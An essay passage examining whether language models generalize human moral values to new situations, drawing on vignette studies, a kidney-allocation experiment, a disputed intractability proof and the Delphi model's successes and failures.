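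*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that existing tests mostly measure whether models share people's values and seldom whether they can apply a moral principle correctly. The summer camp cases by Jin and colleagues come closer to testing whether models can apply a principle. People may disagree about how much a noisy belly flop matters, but they should be able to agree that it defeats the purpose of a rule against noise.

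## From verdicts on stories to how values generalize

Applying a principle well matters most where nobody has supplied the answer in advance. Some researchers expect models to do badly there, because the values a model picks up from human text won't carry over to unfamiliar situations as people's values do. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. What someone values shows in how they treat cases unlike the ones they learned from.
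2. Agreement on familiar cases is compatible with many different ways of judging new ones.
3. Models agree with people on familiar vignettes and disagree with them on altered ones.
4. So models have not learned what guides people, and will disagree with them even more in stranger situations.

Schröder and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They expect models to generalize to similar wording but not to similar meaning, and least of all to tasks that never occurred in training. They ask whether models can replace participants in psychology experiments, so applying the argument to values goes further than they do.

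Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, were much more hopeful. They trained a model called Delphi directly on people's moral judgments and reported "strong generalization capabilities" in new situations.

### Many ways to extend the same verdicts

The second step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone dies and whether the person acting meant harm, describe a moral case completely. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A model could agree with people on 464 of them, the number of scenarios in the study by Dillion and colleagues, and still give either verdict on each of the other 560. That allows 2⁵⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁶⁸, different sets of verdicts, and only one of them matches people on every case.

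The same is true of a child who has heard verdicts on 464 cases. Neither children nor models pick one of the possible continuations at random. Machine learning researchers call a system's built-in tendency to prefer some continuations over others its inductive bias. Without one, learning would be hopeless, since the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is better than another on arbitrary problems. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images. They seem to learn natural images easily because their built-in assumptions suit such images.

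How much agreement on familiar cases tells us therefore depends on how closely a model's inductive bias resembles people's, which we can't determine from those cases. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, for instance, OpenHermes agreed with people on few of the original dilemmas, but its judgments shifted much as people's did when the context changed.

### Judging a patient and allocating a kidney

The first step is partly about how someone *treats* new cases, but nearly all the evidence so far consists of verdicts. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to judge a person's responsibility and also to make a decision that the judgment might affect. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the illness. The researchers tested 12 models, seven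 of them both with and without reasoning, and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

People rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models averaged 4.43. Both averages are near the top of the scale, so the question left little room for disagreement. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B, and the rest would decide at random. Models with reasoning switched on chose patient A only 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most models nearly always decided at random, even when the researchers reworded that option as "flip a coin" or asked about the kidney without the other questions.

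The responsibility ratings alone would have been a poor guide to the decisions, which supports the second step of the argument. The fourth step has weaker support. About 29% of people also decided at random, so the models sided with a human minority. The models also rated deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). When a model rated patient B highly responsible but still decided at random, its written reasoning usually mentioned that responsibility but gave priority to fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, but here it was consistent with the ratings and decisions.

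Hosseini and colleagues say both that the models fail to translate moral knowledge into action and that they hold a stable commitment to equal treatment. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the second fits the data better. If a model judges that habits shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, and then ignores habits when choosing, its choice follows its judgment. The researchers themselves note that no consensus favours the human majority's choice.

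The models also gave more weight than people did to what patient B could have known. When patient B could not have learned about the health risk, people's ratings hardly changed, while the models assigned much less responsibility. The models treated a patient who had received false advice, from either a person or an AI, much like one who never had access to the facts. This too looks like a human principle, informed consent, applied more strictly than most people apply it.

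The models also extended their judgments in different ways. Llama 4 Scout chose patient A almost every time and never decided at random. Claude Haiku without reasoning always decided at random when the patients needed a kidney or treatment for lung cancer, but chose patient A in 85% of trials when they needed a hip replacement. In the hip story, smoking doesn't cause the disease but complicates recovery from surgery, so the model's choices may have reflected who would benefit more. There are no human answers to the hip questions for comparison.

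The kidney decisions in the study involved imaginary patients, so they were also answers to vignettes. A model that controlled a real waiting list would have different instructions and much messier information. People's conduct also departs from their stated judgments, usually because of self-interest or situational pressure, and a chatbot answering a questionnaire faces little of either. The study therefore shows that one kind of verdict is a poor guide to another, but it leaves open whether either kind predicts what a model would do.

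### People who disagree with one another

The argument also assumes that people all extend their values in the same way. One of the 30 pairs that Schröder and colleagues wrote concerns someone who always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. The reworded version replaces "things for themselves" with "food for their children". People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but their standard deviation rose from 1.46 to 2.34 points, so they disagreed more about the new version. GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.70 and 3.81.

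We can measure the model's distance from the average in units of people's own disagreement:

(3.70 − 2.56) / 1.46 = 0.78 and (3.81 + 0.32) / 2.34 = 1.76.

GPT-4o-mini was well within the normal human range on the original sentence but was an outlier on the reworded one. It was probably not alone, since some participants must have approved strongly to produce such a wide spread. One unusual opinion about debts wouldn't show that a person lacked human values, but the same model was also 1.9 standard deviations *below* the average on shaving the elder and 2.0 below on closing the elevator door on a mosquito. A person could be that far from the average on any one of these, but only a very unusual person would be that far from it on all three.

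A fairer version of the third step would therefore compare the model with individual participants. One could calculate how far each participant's ratings were, on average, from everyone else's across all the reworded sentences, and see where the model falls in that distribution. If it fell in the middle, its disagreement with the average would be no reason to think its values generalize differently from a person's.

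Some of the disagreement also comes from the form of the answer. When a model tends to answer "no" whichever way Huang phrases the question, that tendency is weak evidence about its values and should not be counted as a failure to generalize them. It can still cause problems in new situations, because it matters most in close cases, and a model's judgments may well be close more often in situations that were rare in its training data.

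### Small edits and strange situations

The step from altered vignettes to "stranger situations" assumes that a model that fails after a small change must fail worse after a large one. The explanation that Schröder and colleagues prefer gives a reason to doubt this. If GPT-4o-mini condemned the shave because the sentence closely resembles one about humiliating an old man, the error came from the text's familiarity. A situation unlike anything in the training text would not cause this kind of error.

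The model might be asked whether it is wrong to pause one of two identical copies of a person for a week. It may judge this badly for some other reason, such as lacking a relevant principle or picking a poor analogy. The result for the shaved elder doesn't show how likely that is, because elders and beards are ordinary things. Nearly everything in the other experiments is ordinary too, so all these experiments test only mild novelty.

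Disagreement among people is also a bigger problem in the strange case, because they have never had to settle what they think about pausing copies and would probably split. The more unusual the situation, the less of a shared human judgment there may be to compare a model's answer with.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that would make most of these experiments unnecessary. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that no practical method can learn to behave as people do from examples of their behaviour.

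They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many pairs as she likes of a situation *s* and what a human did in it. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is certain to exist. She has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, a program that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, and when she does, her program only has to beat guessing by the margin ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, though no faster than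 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n* and a description of 1,000 bits, being right 25.1% of the time would be enough.

This requirement is far weaker than responding like humans on *all* inputs, which is how Schröder and colleagues describe the task, so the theorem is much more surprising.

The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to work out which is true. A 2022 result by Hirahara implies that this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows astronomically as the strings get longer.

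Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Give her method pairs from the puzzle, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
2. Test the program that it produces on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

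Each part of this procedure is fast, so the puzzle would be tractable after all. Since it isn't, the fast learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any supposedly humanlike AI built in the near future will be a "decoy", which goes wrong in exponentially many situations and looks human only until someone tests it rigorously. They include the proposal to replace experimental participants with models among the mistakes that follow from ignoring this. If they are right, the fourth step of the argument hardly needs the first three.

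Guerzhoy objects to the first part of the procedure, which gives Dr. Ingenia's method data from an arbitrary source, although she only needed a method that works on *human* behaviour. Such a method might fail completely on the puzzle, and then there is no contradiction. In Guerzhoy's view, the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a program can generate, which computer scientists already knew.

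Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks do it. It would imply the same about telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial to learn. The mistake is like concluding that a particular logic puzzle is intractable because no fast method solves every puzzle of its kind. Many individual puzzles are easy because of their structure, and human behaviour has a lot of structure too. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

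This objection seems right, and it defeats the proof as an argument about people. The theorem covers patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as behaviour determined by a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, and nobody has shown that moral judgment is like that. Models' success on simple vignettes suggests it isn't, because they beat guessing by far more than the theorem's tiny margin. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the theorem allows success when situations are short and simple. But then it doesn't establish how long or complicated a moral situation has to be before learning fails.

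Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour and a demonstration that it contains patterns as hard as the artificial ones. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including scrambling algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that the learner's task may become easy if the data include people's written intermediate steps, and may be rather pointless if they don't. Moral judgment seems an unlikely place to find such patterns anyway, since people rarely judge a lie by doing a long calculation.

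A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. This answers the broad claim that creating humanlike minds is intractable. It is less useful against the narrower claim about learning from behaviour, because evolution didn't produce people by imitating a record of what people do. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved learning can't succeed, not that it will.

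### Delphi and 1.7 million judgments

Experiments can test whether a system *does* learn moral judgment from examples, and Delphi was a direct attempt to train one that way. Jiang and colleagues started with a language model specialized in common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by people recruited online. Delphi was meant to predict what people would say about an act. This was in keeping with the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 idea that one could find patterns in ethics by starting from the considered judgments of many people.

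On examples from the collection that it had not seen in training, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It also handled the kind of small edit that GPT-4o-mini failed on. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Jiang and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate Delphi's strengths, so we can't tell from them how often it handled such edits correctly, but they show that a language model can respond sensibly to a change in a single word.

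Delphi's lead of more than 30 points over GPT-3 is evidence that training on human judgments helps. Part of the lead probably comes from Delphi's training on the collection's style of question and answer, since GPT-3 did very well on the collection that Albrecht and colleagues used with only labelled examples in its prompt.

The more serious limitation is that the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, where machine learning researchers expect generalization to work. On the exceptions to rules collected by Jin and colleagues, Delphi's accuracy fell to about what it would have scored by always answering "no". The two tests differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so we can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliarity. Still, a system that had learned why people make rules should have done better than one that never allows an exception.

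Excuses caused trouble elsewhere too. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggles with acts that may be unlawful. In their view, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might. To judge both cases correctly, a system has to weigh the reason against the danger, which it can learn only indirectly from a list of verdicts on other acts.

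Members of the public soon asked Delphi more than four million questions that its makers had not chosen. Carnegie Council reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. It is sensible to judge the larger sum more harshly, but the cutoff is strange. Much worse, visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. According to Nautilus, it also rated becoming a robot as "bad" and becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Many people might agree, because a cyborg remains partly human. Without a survey, nobody can tell whether Delphi extended human values here or only reflected associations with the two words.

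Critics also doubted that the training examples were representative. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that learning from examples requires a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear how anyone could recognize one. The answers also mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. A model that learns a single category of "bad" from all of these may predict people's words well but be unable to tell which considerations should carry over to a new moral problem.

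Jiang and colleagues seem to have concluded, similarly, that examples alone are not enough. According to Schröder and colleagues' summary of the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Delphi substantially outperformed general models like GPT-4 but inherited biases and cultural limits from its training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend combining such models with systems that state moral theories explicitly.

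### Would it take a human brain?

Children learn to judge roughly as the people around them do, and they see far fewer than 1.7 million labelled examples. One explanation is that they start with a human brain, which has the same inductive bias that shaped everyone else's judgments. This suggests a stronger conclusion than the four-step argument reaches: perhaps *only* a system with the basic organization of a human mind would generalize values as people do. An emulated brain, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular person's brain works, would be such a system.

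This argument has some merit. Convolutional networks show that a design suited to a subject can make that subject much easier to learn. Schröder and colleagues also cite Bowers and colleagues' criticism that Centaur isn't constrained by the limits of human cognition, so it can behave in ways no person would. A system that never gets tired or forgets might likewise extend a moral rule further than any person would.

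The experiments with altered stories don't establish the stronger conclusion, however, because none of them varied the architecture while keeping the training the same. Llama's base model, its chatbot version and Centaur all share an architecture, but only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, which points to training. Centaur failed on the reworded sentences, so adding human data of that kind was not enough. But that data hardly concerned morality, so the failure doesn't show that the architecture was at fault. Delphi had far more relevant data and handled some similar edits, although nobody appears to have tested it on the same 30 pairs.

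To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to give systems of different designs the same training text and the same further training, then compare shifts in their verdicts with shifts in people's. Even if every existing design failed, "only" would be too strong, because an untried design might succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are strongly sceptical of humanlike AI, allow in setting up their proof that many algorithms could differ from human cognition and still behave in a sufficiently humanlike way, but they doubt that anyone could find one by learning from data.

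Their theorem wouldn't count against an emulated brain even if it applied to people. Dr. Ingenia receives only situations and behaviours, while someone who scanned a brain would also have information about its structure. They reject engineering human cognition in general, but their formal problem covers only learning it from behaviour.

A brain emulation that judged new dilemmas as people do would still be poor evidence about architecture, because it would copy everything the person had learned as well as the architecture of their brain. A newborn's brain has that architecture but hasn't yet formed opinions about moral dilemmas. Adults who share it also disagree, as they did about who should get the kidney, so a human brain doesn't guarantee any particular way of extending values. At most, we could expect an emulation to extend them as one person would.

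Even this might fail where it would matter most. An emulation might run at many times normal speed or have to decide how to treat copies of itself. No human has been in either position, so there would be no human verdicts to compare with its own.
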